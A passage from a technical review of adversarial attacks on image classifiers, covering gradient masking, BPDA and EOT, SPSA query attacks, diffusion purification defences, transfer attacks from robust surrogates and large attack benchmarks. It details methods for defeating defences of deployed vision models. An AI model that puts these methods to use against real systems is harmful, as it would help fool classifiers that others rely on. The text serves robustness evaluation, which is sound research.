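F is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, so the model makes an error when F falls below zero. The patterns change the pixels by a finite amount, so some of them push JPEG coefficients across rounding boundaries. SPSA can therefore measure an effect that the derivative does not capture, because the derivative is zero between boundaries.

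With 8,192 patterns per step and up to 100 steps, the search may need about 1.6 million classifications for one image, although many attacks finished in fewer than ten steps. Using too few patterns makes a model look more robust than it is. In a preliminary test on 100 images, an undefended ResNet-50 kept 29% accuracy with 256 patterns per step, 21% with 512, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192.

They used the same search, SPSA, to check adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 network trained with Mądry and colleagues' PGD method kept 47% accuracy against PGD at ε = 8 and 51% against SPSA. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. This makes gradient masking a much less likely explanation for the 47%. It doesn't prove that the remaining images are safe, since both searches could miss the same perturbations.

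### Two general techniques

Athalye and colleagues reached similar conclusions with attacks that still use gradients. They examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference whose developers claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a formal proof. Seven relied on what Athalye's team calls obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking that follows directly from a defence's design. The team defeated six of these seven completely and one partially, under the conditions each defence's developers had set.

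Their method for random defences, expectation over transformation (EOT), is the averaging of gradients that reduced random resizing and padding to 0% accuracy. For defences without usable derivatives, they introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces D_t with an approximation but still runs the real transformation to compute the output. The straight-through estimator is its simplest form, with the identity in place of D_t:

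$$\nabla_x J(m(t(x)),\, y) \;\approx\; \nabla_z J(m(z),\, y)\Big|_{z = t(x)}$$

The attacker proceeds as against an undefended classifier, but takes the gradient at the transformed image, which is often enough to defeat the defence. If compression erases the latest change, the next gradient comes from an image that the classifier still labels correctly, so the attacker keeps adding to the perturbation until some of it survives.

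The attackers used this form of BPDA against JPEG compression and colour reduction, EOT against random cropping, and both together against total variation minimisation and quilting. Even with the strongest of these transformations, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget the defence's developers had considered.

The two groups' results agree, which is good evidence that these weaknesses are real. Both groups also attacked PixelDefend, an early defence that uses an image generator to move each image closer to the training data. At ε = 8, SPSA reduced its accuracy to 10% and BPDA reduced it to 9%.

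Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- Single-step attacks do better than iterated ones.
- Attacks without access to the model do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Any of these signs is a reason to distrust a test, but their absence is much weaker evidence that the test is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object that researchers had begun to treat the list as sufficient proof that a defence does not depend on masking. They argue that some masked defences don't show these signs, particularly those that add random noise to the network.

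### How the ranking changes with the attack

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) compared defences under several kinds of attack. Its eight ImageNet models included an Inception v3 with ensemble adversarial training and two models that placed a defence in front of an ordinary Inception v3, one using JPEG compression and the other random resizing and padding. The white-box attacks used BPDA and EOT where needed. The transfer attacks used a 152-layer ResNet as the surrogate, and the query attacks used the target's scores or labels.

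They plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget ε instead of reporting it at a single budget, because the ranking of two defences can change as ε grows. On CIFAR-10, for instance, TRADES, a later form of adversarial training, was more accurate than the original PGD method at about ε = 13 but less accurate at about ε = 38. They also plotted accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries.

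On ImageNet, the best defence under white-box attack was feature denoising, a ResNet-152 with added denoising layers and PGD-based adversarial training. It did better than ensemble adversarial training, JPEG, and random resizing and padding. Under query attacks, random resizing and padding was the most accurate in most cases, along with another random defence. JPEG also did better than the undefended network, sometimes much better.

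The table shows some of the paper's CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, at ε = 8. The RSE defence adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions. SPSA and NATTACK are query attacks, both limited to 20,000 queries per image.

| Defence | Clean | White-box I-FGSM | Transferred I-FGSM | SPSA | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 0.0 | 70.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| JPEG | 80.9 | 3.2 | 58.9 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
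| RSE | 86.1 | 23.5 | 60.0 | 78.7 | 48.6 |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3 | 48.3 | 70.2 | 61.1 | 48.6 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 56.8 | 72.2 | 64.9 | 55.8 |

A white-box attack reduces the undefended network's accuracy to 0% and that of the network with PGD adversarial training to 48.3%, yet the two appear equally robust in the transfer column. This is partly because the transfer images came from a surrogate trained with TRADES (or with PGD, when TRADES was the target) and transferred poorly to an ordinary network. The undefended network has lower transfer accuracy with JPEG compression than without it because JPEG causes more errors on clean images. The transfer attack lowers accuracy by about 22 points in both cases.

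RSE ranks first under SPSA and third under white-box attack. Dong and colleagues think its random predictions make SPSA's gradient estimates unreliable. NATTACK has the same query limit but, instead of estimating a gradient, learns which region around the image is likely to contain adversarial examples. It reduces RSE's accuracy by 30 points more than SPSA does, so RSE's first place depends on the type of attack used.

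The query limit can also explain why JPEG compression retained some accuracy under query attacks on ImageNet, although Uesato and colleagues' SPSA search had reduced it to 0%. That search could use about 80 times as many classifications per image. An attacker who must pay for each query or avoid notice may be restricted to a number of queries closer to the smaller limit, but a defence that depends on this limit still has adversarial examples.

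### Defending only against attackers without access

The developers of a defence can reply that real attackers often lack the model's weights and can't send it test images, so white-box results describe a threat the defence was never meant to stop. Athalye and colleagues accepted this argument for ensemble adversarial training and left that defence out of their case study. Uesato and colleagues also recognised progress against attackers without access to the model, citing both ensemble adversarial training and the guided denoiser.

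A defence that stops most adversarial images made with several surrogate models and attack methods is useful against an attacker who can only use those methods. An attacker who gets a single attempt may not find the perturbations that a white-box search would.

The denoiser withstood the winning attack of 2017 on most images, but this doesn't show that few adversarial examples exist or that new transfer attacks will fail. Two years later, even attackers without access to the model could fool it more than four times in five by combining input diversity with gradient smoothing, though with a larger average perturbation budget.

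The reply also doesn't justify tests on the bare classifier. Those tests assume, strangely, that the attacker has the exact weights but doesn't know about the preprocessing. Athalye and Carlini point out that even an attacker without access to the model may know which defence it uses. JPEG compression and random resizing and padding are public methods, so an attacker can put them in front of a surrogate, which is very similar to what input diversity does.

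Researchers still disagree about how much access to assume the attacker has. Athalye and colleagues think that any convincing test should give the attacker at least the architecture, the training method and the ability to send queries. That is reasonable for a public service that returns labels. For a system that never returns its outputs, a transfer-only test may be closer to the real threat, provided the attacker can still build surrogates that include the defence.

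### Purification defences since 2024

Recent preprocessing defences such as DiffPure, which cleans an image in many small steps, are harder to test because they change the image much more. Wang and colleagues found that JPEG compression and simple blurring leave clean images nearly unchanged, so BPDA's identity approximation works well on them. Diffusion purifiers make large structured changes even to clean images, so the approximation fails.

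An attack can also fail when it uses gradients from a network trained to copy the purifier's output. Räber and colleagues had defeated JPEG this way, but when they tried it on a diffusion purifier at ε = 8, accuracy was 69% with the attack and 68% without it. They suspect that the purifier's output varied too much between runs for the network to learn.

The alternative is to compute the exact gradient, but standard software keeps every intermediate result and soon runs out of memory. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai avoid this as follows:

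1. Run the purifier and save only the image and the random noise at each step.
2. Starting from the last step, recompute one step at a time from the saved image and noise.
3. Multiply the gradient so far by the derivative of that step, discard the working data, and move back to the previous step.

This gives the exact gradient for that run of the purifier. The graphics memory needed no longer grows with the number of steps, but the computation takes about twice as long. The table shows accuracies in per cent on 510 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8. Each answer is averaged over 50 runs of the purifier, and both attacks average gradients over 20 runs.

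| Purifier | Clean | BPDA with identity | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.3 | 86.1 | 41.8 |
| Diffusion model with discrete steps | 90.8 | 76.5 | 35.5 |
| Energy-based model | 84.5 | 49.8 | 6.1 |

The energy-based purifier, from *Stochastic Security*, moves the image in 1,500 small random steps towards one that is likely under its model. Du and colleagues retrained it with a smoother activation function before the test, so the 6.1% isn't a result for the original model. But both attacks in the table were run against the retrained version, and their results differ greatly.

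DiffPure's developers estimated the gradient in their main tests with the adjoint method, which saves memory, and reported 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 at ε = 4, they reported 40.9%, while the exact-gradient attack reduced accuracy to 22%. The new ImageNet test used only 100 images, so 22% is a rough figure, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the 19-point difference.

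In these results, DiffPure does better than JPEG because it keeps some accuracy under a strong adaptive attack. Researchers disagree about the reason. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the purifier's random choices and concluded that such defences mainly use randomness to evade attacks and can't really remove the perturbation. Lucas and colleagues had frozen DiffPure's randomness and concluded that noise removal provided most of the robustness.

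DiffPure also does badly against perturbations without a strict limit on each pixel. *TARO* (2026) tested a version of DiffPure with DiffBreak, an attack that makes broad, smooth changes and limits how different the image looks overall. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.0%. The same paper proposes a new purifier that held up much better, both against direct DiffBreak attacks and against images DiffBreak generated to attack the DiffPure version.

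Testing practice has improved, but not in every paper. *NADD* (2026) tests its purifier with PGD and 20 random draws per step, and warns that the adjoint method can overstate robustness. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) credits part of its white-box accuracy to operations that block gradients from reaching the attacker, a kind of protection that BPDA and gradient-free search overcame in 2018.

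An attack can miss perturbations that would work even when its gradient is exact. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on web pages that AI agents read as images. Continuing its attack to 180 steps on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points and a second purifier's by 2.5. On ten pages, the purifiers still scored 30% and 35% when the budget was raised to 128, which is enough to turn any image uniformly grey. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses, but the attack may also have missed effective perturbations.

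Adversarial training still has the better record on ImageNet. Räber and colleagues ran a white-box PGD attack at ε = 4 on eleven leading adversarially trained networks, which kept 58% to 71% accuracy. A standard ResNet-50 behind a preprocessing defence kept at most 39% against the strongest attack they tried on each codec, and only 5% with JPEG. The adversarially trained networks also had larger, newer architectures, so their training may not explain the whole difference. When the adversarial images were made against the undefended ResNet-50, JPEG gave the highest accuracy of all the codecs, at 66%.

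## Attacks made on robust surrogate models

Most of the transfer tests described so far use ordinary networks as surrogates, even when the targets are adversarially trained. But an attacker can download an adversarially trained network just as easily. RobustBench, a public collection of defended models ranked by their accuracy under AutoAttack, offers dozens. Four recent papers test such surrogates and find that success rates on robust targets usually rise, sometimes severalfold. A low success rate against a defended model may therefore be due to the choice of surrogate.

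### Matching the surrogate to the target

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks on 181 models, including the surrogates. On each dataset they compared undefended surrogates with three defended ones: the worst, the median and the best under a white-box AutoAttack. The budget was ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 4 on ImageNet. These are the targets' average error rates over the nine attacks, in per cent of all images:

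| Targets | No attack | Undefended surrogates | Median defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 12 undefended | 6.0 | 77.4 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 66 defended | 12.3 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| ImageNet, 68 undefended | 24.2 | 57.4 | 32.4 |
| ImageNet, 17 defended | 28.3 | 30.0 | 32.6 |

The attacks work best when the surrogate and target are both defended or both undefended. On the defended ImageNet targets, adversarial images made on undefended surrogates raise the error 1.7 points above the clean error, compared with 4.2 points for those made on the median defended surrogate.

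A surrogate's original training doesn't always determine how an attack performs. The LGV attack continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate before computing the perturbation. Starting from the median defended CIFAR-10 surrogate, it caused 91.9% error on undefended targets but only 18.7% on defended ones, a pattern expected from an undefended surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training removes the surrogate's robustness.

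They also tested ten CIFAR-10 surrogates spread across the RobustBench ranking. For each attack, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and the attack's success on defended targets was between −0.5 and 0.5, so they concluded that the degree of robustness matters little. But with only ten surrogates, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### The game between attacker and defender

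Fenaux and colleagues then treat the choice of models as a game. The defender deploys a defended or an undefended target, the attacker picks a defended or an undefended surrogate, and the attacker's payoff is the target's error rate. For VNI-FGSM, a refinement of the momentum attack, the payoffs on ImageNet are:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
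| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender announces a defended target, the attacker responds with a defended surrogate and causes 36.41% error. If the defender keeps the choice secret, they can deploy the undefended model with some probability q. The best q makes both surrogates equally good for the attacker:

$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q)$$

This gives q = 0.215 and an expected error of 36.07%, so secrecy lowers the expected error by 0.34 points. Secrecy helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, secrecy made no difference on CIFAR-10 and lowered the expected error by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

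They conclude that transparency can conflict with security. The effect is very small, though, and in the VNI-FGSM example it depends on errors on clean images. With a defended surrogate, the attack adds 10.6 points of error to undefended targets and 8.1 to defended ones. The undefended targets have a lower total error only because they make fewer mistakes on clean images. If the payoff counted only the added errors, the defender should always deploy the defended model and would gain nothing from secrecy.

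Attacks add much more error to defended targets when the surrogate is also defended. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from undefended surrogates adds 4.61 points of error to defended targets, while the best from the defended surrogate adds 17.19, or 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet, access to a defended surrogate raises the expected added error from 3.67 to 7.89 points, a factor of 2.15. Tests that use only undefended surrogates therefore understate the expected loss of accuracy by these factors.

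Both factors are calculated after subtracting the clean error. The total error rises from 16.9% to 29.5% on CIFAR-10, a factor of only 1.74, and from 32.0% to 36.2% on ImageNet, a factor of only 1.13. Multiplying a published error rate by 3.73 would therefore greatly overestimate the effect.

### The same comparison with one architecture

A defended surrogate may differ from an undefended one in architecture as well as training. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), which compares 13 attacks and eight defences on ImageNet at ε = 4, reduces this problem by using two WideResNet-101-2 surrogates, one ordinary and one robust. Attacks that need several surrogates use ensembles instead.

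Against an undefended ResNet-50, the ordinary surrogates were better by 35 points on average. Against four robust targets, the robust surrogates were better by about 6.4 points. For example, GHOST, an attack that randomly alters its surrogate to imitate an ensemble, had these success rates in per cent:

| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | 49.4 | 18.0 |
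| Robust Swin-L (a large vision transformer) | 0.5 | 8.2 |

These rates count every image whose predicted label changes, so they aren't directly comparable with the error rates of Fenaux and colleagues.

Robust surrogates raised BASES's rate on the robust Swin-L from 1.3% to 12.6%, the highest of any attack. But BASES queries the target to set each surrogate's weight, and its robust ensemble included Swin-B, a smaller network with the same design and developers as the target. The GHOST result is therefore better evidence for transfer between robust models in general.

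Djilani and colleagues offer a likely reason for the matching effect. They compared models' gradients on 1,000 images and found that the gradients of robust targets were closer in direction to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates, even across very different architectures.

A defence that combines a robust network with an ordinary one ranked second on RobustBench, yet several attacks from ordinary surrogates fooled it more often than they fooled much older adversarially trained models. Matching between surrogate and target can also explain this result. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the defence's ordinary component makes it vulnerable to these attacks. A defence's rank under white-box attack may therefore poorly predict how it will do in a transfer test.

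### When input diversity reduces transfer

Jiang and Chen tested whether input diversity, the attack's random resizing and padding, also helps when the surrogate is robust. They ran MI-FGSM with and without input diversity on two ResNet-50 surrogates, one ordinary and one trained against PGD at ε = 4. The test used 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16, with five random seeds and four normally trained targets. These are the success rates in per cent of all images:

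| Target | Ordinary surrogate | With input diversity | Robust surrogate | With input diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 51.9 | 66.5 | 86.0 | 80.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.9 | 49.2 | 82.3 | 75.5 |
| Swin-B | 40.9 | 54.1 | 68.6 | 55.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 50.7 |
| Average | 44.0 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 65.7 |

This is called the Scissors Effect because the two success curves move apart as the probability of resizing rises. Even with input diversity, the robust surrogate is still better on average. In a separate test of the two operations, resizing lowered the success of attacks made on robust surrogates by 9.7 points and shifting the image lowered it by 2.3, while both raised it for ordinary surrogates.

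With Swin-B as the target, input diversity lowered the success of all ten attacks tested when they were made on the robust surrogate, and raised the success of nine of them when they were made on the ordinary one. Only four of the differences for each surrogate were clearly larger than sampling error, and the attacks are closely related, so the results are weaker evidence than ten independent experiments would be.

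These robust surrogates do very well against undefended targets, whereas those used by Fenaux and colleagues and by Djilani and colleagues did badly. The perturbation budget probably explains much of the difference, since both teams used ε = 4 on ImageNet. When Jiang and Chen lowered their budget to 4, the robust surrogate led only narrowly without input diversity, 34.9% to 32.5%, and trailed with it, 32.0% to 47.1%.

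The surrogate's training budget matters too. The next table gives success rates on an ordinary Swin-B at ε = 16, using ResNet-50 surrogates that differ only in the budget of their adversarial training:

| Training budget | No input diversity | With input diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 41.2 | 54.2 |
| 0.5 | 88.4 | 82.9 |
| 1 | 86.0 | 79.1 |
| 2 | 78.4 | 65.9 |
| 4 | 62.2 | 51.3 |
| 8 | 44.4 | 37.8 |

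A very small amount of adversarial training more than doubles transfer, while a large amount gives almost no advantage over ordinary training. Calling a surrogate "robust" is therefore too vague. These results don't contradict the weak correlations that Fenaux and colleagues found, which concern defended CIFAR-10 targets.

### The bias and variance account

Jiang and Chen model the surrogate's gradient as a useful signal, shared with the target, plus random noise. They propose that averaging gradients over resized copies, as input diversity does, cancels some of the noise (the variance) but also turns the signal away from its original direction (the bias).

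Let ρ be the ratio of signal to noise, c the cosine similarity between the signal before and after resizing, and b the noise left after averaging, relative to the remaining signal. The attack direction then aligns with the useful signal by

$$A_{without} = \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}}, \qquad A_{with} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + b/\rho}}$$

Suppose that c = 0.9 and b = 0.1. At ρ = 1, the value measured for the ordinary ResNet-50, input diversity raises the alignment from 0.71 to 0.86. At ρ = 37, the value for the robust ResNet-50, it lowers the alignment from 0.99 to 0.90, because there is almost no noise to remove.

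Direct measurements mostly fit this account. Averaging over 20 resized copies cut the gradient's variance to 6% of a single plain gradient's in the ordinary ResNet-50, but raised it to 138% in the robust network. The gradient's direction and size changed by about the same amount in both networks. Variance fell for all six ordinary surrogates and rose for eight of the nine robust ones.

The exception is the ResNet-50 trained at ε = 8, where input diversity lowered success by 6.6 points. It should have helped, since the model's gradients were as noisy as an ordinary network's and averaging reduced the noise.

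The account also failed when Jiang and Chen used it to make predictions. They used a version of the model to compute a threshold for each surrogate, and tested this on seven surrogates they hadn't used before. The thresholds predicted harm for all seven, but only two were harmed and the other five gained 10 to 23 points. Jiang and Chen had estimated the thresholds with 20 resized copies per step, although the attack uses one, and real gradients didn't change with resizing in the simple linear way the model assumes.

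SSA, an attack that randomly changes an image's frequency content, loses 15.6 points when combined with input diversity on the robust surrogate. Another prediction was that SSA would make the gradients more consistent, but it made them less so. The account is offered as a candidate, and the interaction with SSA remains unexplained.

A simpler rule had better results on ImageNet. It compares the gradient at the original image with gradients at slightly altered copies, and turns input diversity off if their average cosine similarity exceeds 0.92. With this threshold fixed in advance, the rule correctly predicted whether input diversity would help or hurt for all seven new ImageNet surrogates, though one of the effects was too small to confirm. On CIFAR-100, where input diversity changed attack success by no more than 1.5 points either way, the rule was right for three of seven surrogates. Over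 27 cases on three datasets it was right 21 times, as often as a prediction based only on whether the surrogate was adversarially trained.

### What this means for robust targets

Jiang and Chen warn that leaving input diversity on with a robust surrogate makes the tested model look more robust than it is. This follows from their main results for normally trained targets, but those results can't show whether the same is true for defended ones.

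Smaller tests by Jiang and Chen suggest that input diversity may not weaken attacks made on robust surrogates when the target is also robust. On CIFAR-10, it weakened attacks made on one robust surrogate by 6.8 points against an ordinary VGG-16 but strengthened them by 0.1 points against an adversarially trained target. On CIFAR-100, where all the targets were robust, the effect was close to zero. Jiang and Chen consider the targets' robustness one possible explanation, but the low resolution of the images could also be responsible.

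They also attacked two adversarially trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet, using an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Input diversity raised the success rates from 37.4% to 38.7% on one and from 34.0% to 35.1% on the other. Most of these successes are probably images that the networks would misclassify without an attack, because the same two networks misclassified about 35% and 29% of clean images in another of the paper's experiments. For attacks on robust targets, the evidence for choosing a robust surrogate is therefore much stronger than the evidence for switching input diversity off.

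### Shared weaknesses among robust models

Wang and colleagues, in their work on shared vulnerabilities, tested whether robust models fail on the same perturbations. They used four controls to separate a shared weakness from other causes of error:

- The budget is ε = 4 instead of 16, to limit general damage to the picture.
- Targeted attacks at ε = 16 must produce one chosen wrong label, which general damage would rarely do.
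- Surrogate and target have the same architecture but only one of them is robust, which tests whether a shared architecture is enough for transfer.
- The test includes only images that all the compared systems classify correctly.

They drew 500 such images from the ImageNet-compatible set. The first three rows below give average success rates, in per cent, for images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tried on three other ordinary networks. The last two rows give the rates for transfer between four robust networks of different architectures. OPS, a recent attack based on input transformations, was the strongest of the specialised attacks in their tests.

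| Test | PGD | OPS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks, ε = 16 | 6.2 | 71.9 |
| Ordinary networks, ε = 4 | 2.8 | 14.3 |
| Ordinary networks, targeted, ε = 16 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Robust networks, ε = 4 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Robust networks, ε = 16 | 37.2 | 48.5 |

At ε = 4, OPS succeeded five times as often as PGD when attacks were transferred between ordinary networks, but had no real advantage when they were transferred between robust ones. An attack's lead with an ordinary surrogate may therefore disappear with a robust one. The choice of surrogate can also matter more than the choice of attack. At ε = 16, plain PGD on a robust Swin-B fooled four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time, more often than any specialised attack on the ordinary ResNet-50.

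Sharing an architecture did little to help attacks transfer between ordinary and robust networks. At ε = 4, PGD images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, and those made on the robust network fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time.

The phrase "One Breach Exposes the Family" in the paper's title seems too strong for adversarially trained classifiers at this budget, since 5.8% is a low success rate. However, these networks also resist direct attack. White-box PGD fooled them only 14% to 42% of the time, so the transferred images achieved between a tenth and a third of the white-box rate, compared with about 3% between ordinary networks. Wang and colleagues also mapped which pixels each network's output was sensitive to, and found that the maps were clearly similar among robust networks but almost entirely dissimilar among ordinary ones. This agrees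 with the gradient comparison by Djilani and colleagues.

Purification defences appear to share much more. Wang and colleagues generated adversarial images through a short diffusion purifier and tested them on eight other preprocessing defences at ε = 4. They report an average success rate of 80.4%, or 79.5% excluding the undefended classifier they counted in the average. Against JPEG compression at quality 20, the rate was 82.2%, compared with 19.4% for images made without a purifier.

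In these tests, the surrogate and target used the same ResNet-50 classifier, so the attacker had the target classifier's weights and lacked only its purifier. Wang and colleagues respond that a shared classifier doesn't guarantee success. When they replaced the surrogate's diffusion purifier with a simple averaging filter, success against DiffPure fell from 63.6% to 7.4%. This is good evidence that the choice of surrogate purifier matters, but the 80% success rate doesn't apply to an attacker who must also guess the classifier. That rate may also include some errors the defences make on clean images, because the paper lists clean accuracies of 87% to 98% for the eight defences.

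### What a paper must say about its surrogate

Authors need to state the surrogate's architecture, its training data, and the method and budget of any adversarial training so that readers can compare results on defended models across papers. They should also say whether the attack retrains the surrogate, as LGV does, how often it applies input diversity, and whether the surrogate shares any weights with the target. The success rate on the surrogate itself is also useful, because a robust surrogate may resist the attack, leaving little to transfer.

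If two attacks are run on surrogates that were trained differently, the difference between their scores can't be credited to the attacks. Even with a shared surrogate, the ranking may apply only to that type of network, so a claim that one attack is better against robust models needs results from at least one ordinary and one robust surrogate. A claim about the defence should use the highest success rate over all the surrogates tried, since a real attacker can choose the surrogate.

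A robust surrogate may help less against Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens than it did in these experiments. These three Inception models keep very little accuracy under white-box attack, while the robust ImageNet targets in the experiments are mostly newer networks that keep substantial accuracy.

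## What large comparisons of attacks found, 2020s to 2026

Researchers who introduce an attack usually compare it with a few older ones, and they choose those older attacks, the surrogate model and the settings. Scores from different papers therefore can't show which attack is strongest. Several teams have instead run many attacks under the same conditions. The largest of these comparisons, a February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, covers more than a hundred attacks.

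Most of the adversarial images were made with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ε = 16/255 and ten steps. The original images were the 1,000 from the 2017 competition, reduced from 299 to 224 pixels across. Attacks designed for vision transformers used a transformer as the surrogate, and ensemble attacks used four networks at once. The targets were eight undefended networks, including the surrogate, and five defences.

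### The targets and the main results

The five defences are:

- **Adversarial training (AT):** a network trained with the single-step method of Wong and colleagues, which starts from a random point.
- **Guided denoiser (HGD):** the denoising network that won the 2017 competition.
- **Randomised smoothing (RS):** a classifier that adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes a vote.
- **Neural purification (NRP):** a separate network, trained without labels, that tries to remove the perturbation.
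- **DiffPure:** a purifier that adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model.

Only the guided denoiser was also in the standard table of 2019.

These are some of the success rates in per cent, counted over all images. VGG-16 and ViT are undefended.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | AT | HGD | RS | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
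| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| LTP | 99.8 | 53.5 | 41.1 | 97.3 | 29.4 | 69.8 | 26.0 |
| MEF | 95.3 | 68.4 | 47.6 | 86.7 | 41.2 | 81.6 | 44.3 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 90.6 | 60.9 | 98.1 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 88.9 |
| DRA | 96.8 | 75.3 | 70.8 | 93.2 | 85.7 | 86.4 | 75.3 |

LTP trains a network to produce perturbations. MEF searches for images whose loss stays high under small changes. OPS computes gradients over many random transformations and small random changes to the image. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate before attacking it.

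The strongest attacks now get past DiffPure without using its gradients. OPS fooled it on 88.9% of images. I-FGSM fooled it on 8.7%, which suggests that few of the images OPS succeeded on would have been misclassified without an attack. However, the perturbation budget was four times the one used in DiffPure's adaptive tests on ImageNet.

The attacker may also have had more access to the purified targets than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues don't name the classifiers that labelled the purified images. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024), which tests against a similar set of defences, purified images before passing them to a ResNet-50. If the benchmark did the same, the attacker had the target classifier's architecture and perhaps its exact weights.

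The ensemble results are also a reason for caution, because the classifier behind NRP may have been one of the four surrogates. When Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3 together, success against NRP rose from 58.5% to 93.8%, but success against undefended networks outside those four never exceeded 67.5%.

### A floor near 40%

Success rates against the adversarially trained network vary little between attacks. The rates for I-FGSM and MEF differ by only 8 points there, compared with 61 on the undefended vision transformer. Every untargeted attack in the benchmark succeeds between 38.4% and 50.5% of the time on this network, except OPS at 60.9% and DRA at 70.8%.

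Clean errors are the most likely explanation, but Wang and colleagues don't report any target's clean error, so the evidence has to be indirect.

The clean error is probably no higher than 38.4%, the lowest score in the column, which comes from a generator called ADA. It could be higher only if ADA's perturbations corrected more mistakes than they caused, which is unlikely.

A comparison of two of the weaker attacks, FGSM and I-FGSM, suggests that little of the floor comes from general damage to the picture, the kind that any change of size 16 might cause whatever its direction. If general damage were the main cause, FGSM should do more harm than I-FGSM, since it moves almost every pixel by the full 16 while I-FGSM often moves pixels less. FGSM scores 18 points more than I-FGSM on VGG-16 and 11 more on NRP, but only 0.3 more on the adversarially trained network.

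Results for LTP, a strong attack, give similar evidence. It fools VGG-16 on 99.8% of images and the guided denoiser on 97.3%, but scores only 1.4 points more than I-FGSM on the adversarially trained network. A similar floor may explain why Liang and colleagues' five attacks all scored between 40.9% and 43.5% on their adversarially trained target.

A clean error in the high thirties is plausible for such a network. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) lists five adversarially trained ResNet-50s with clean errors of 26.3% to 45.5% on ImageNet. But the competition images are easier than ImageNet's, so a network that got 38% of them wrong would have to be near the weak end of that range or lose accuracy when the images are reduced to 224 pixels.

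Older results published with the benchmark's software, *TransferAttack*, use a ResNet-18 surrogate and a different set of 1,000 ImageNet images. On the adversarially trained target, I-FGSM scores 30.3% and LTP scores 31.7%, so the floor is about 10 points lower but the gap between the two attacks is again 1.4 points. This is consistent with a floor that depends on the images. However, the developers had selected images that the tested models classified correctly where possible. If they applied that selection to the adversarially trained network, it should have misclassified few of the images before any attack, and the floor would need another explanation.

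Errors that the network makes even without an attack probably account for most of the 40%. Running it once on the 1,000 unaltered images would show whether they do.

The answer matters for how much better one attack is than another. Let e be the reported rate, c the clean error and s the success rate on images that the network first classifies correctly. If the clean errors all remain errors under attack, then

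$$e = c + (1-c)s, \qquad s = \frac{e-c}{1-c}$$

The table shows s, in per cent, for three possible values of c.

| Attack | Reported rate | If c is 20% | If c is 30% | If c is 38% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 24.6 | 13.9 | 2.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 25.8 | 15.1 | 4.2 |
| MEF | 47.6 | 34.5 | 25.1 | 15.5 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 51.1 | 44.1 | 36.9 |
| DRA | 70.8 | 63.5 | 58.3 | 52.9 |

The attacks rank in the same order in every column, but the ratios between their success rates change greatly. MEF is 1.2 times as successful as MI-FGSM by the reported rates, but 3.7 times as successful if the clean error is 38%.

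OPS and DRA cause many errors of their own under any of these assumptions. DRA's result may come from its fine-tuning, which could make the surrogate behave more like a robust network, and robust surrogates usually do better against robust targets. The benchmark doesn't test this explanation, which doesn't obviously apply to OPS because OPS uses the ordinary ResNet-50.

The target was probably also attacked with larger perturbations than it was trained on. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* used a ResNet-50 that Wong's team had trained and released, and describes its training budget, ε = 4, as the most common setting on ImageNet. If Wang and colleagues used the same network, they attacked it at four times that budget, and most attacks still added few errors. Images made on an ordinary surrogate are poorly suited to such a target, so this doesn't show that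 the network would resist a better-matched attack.

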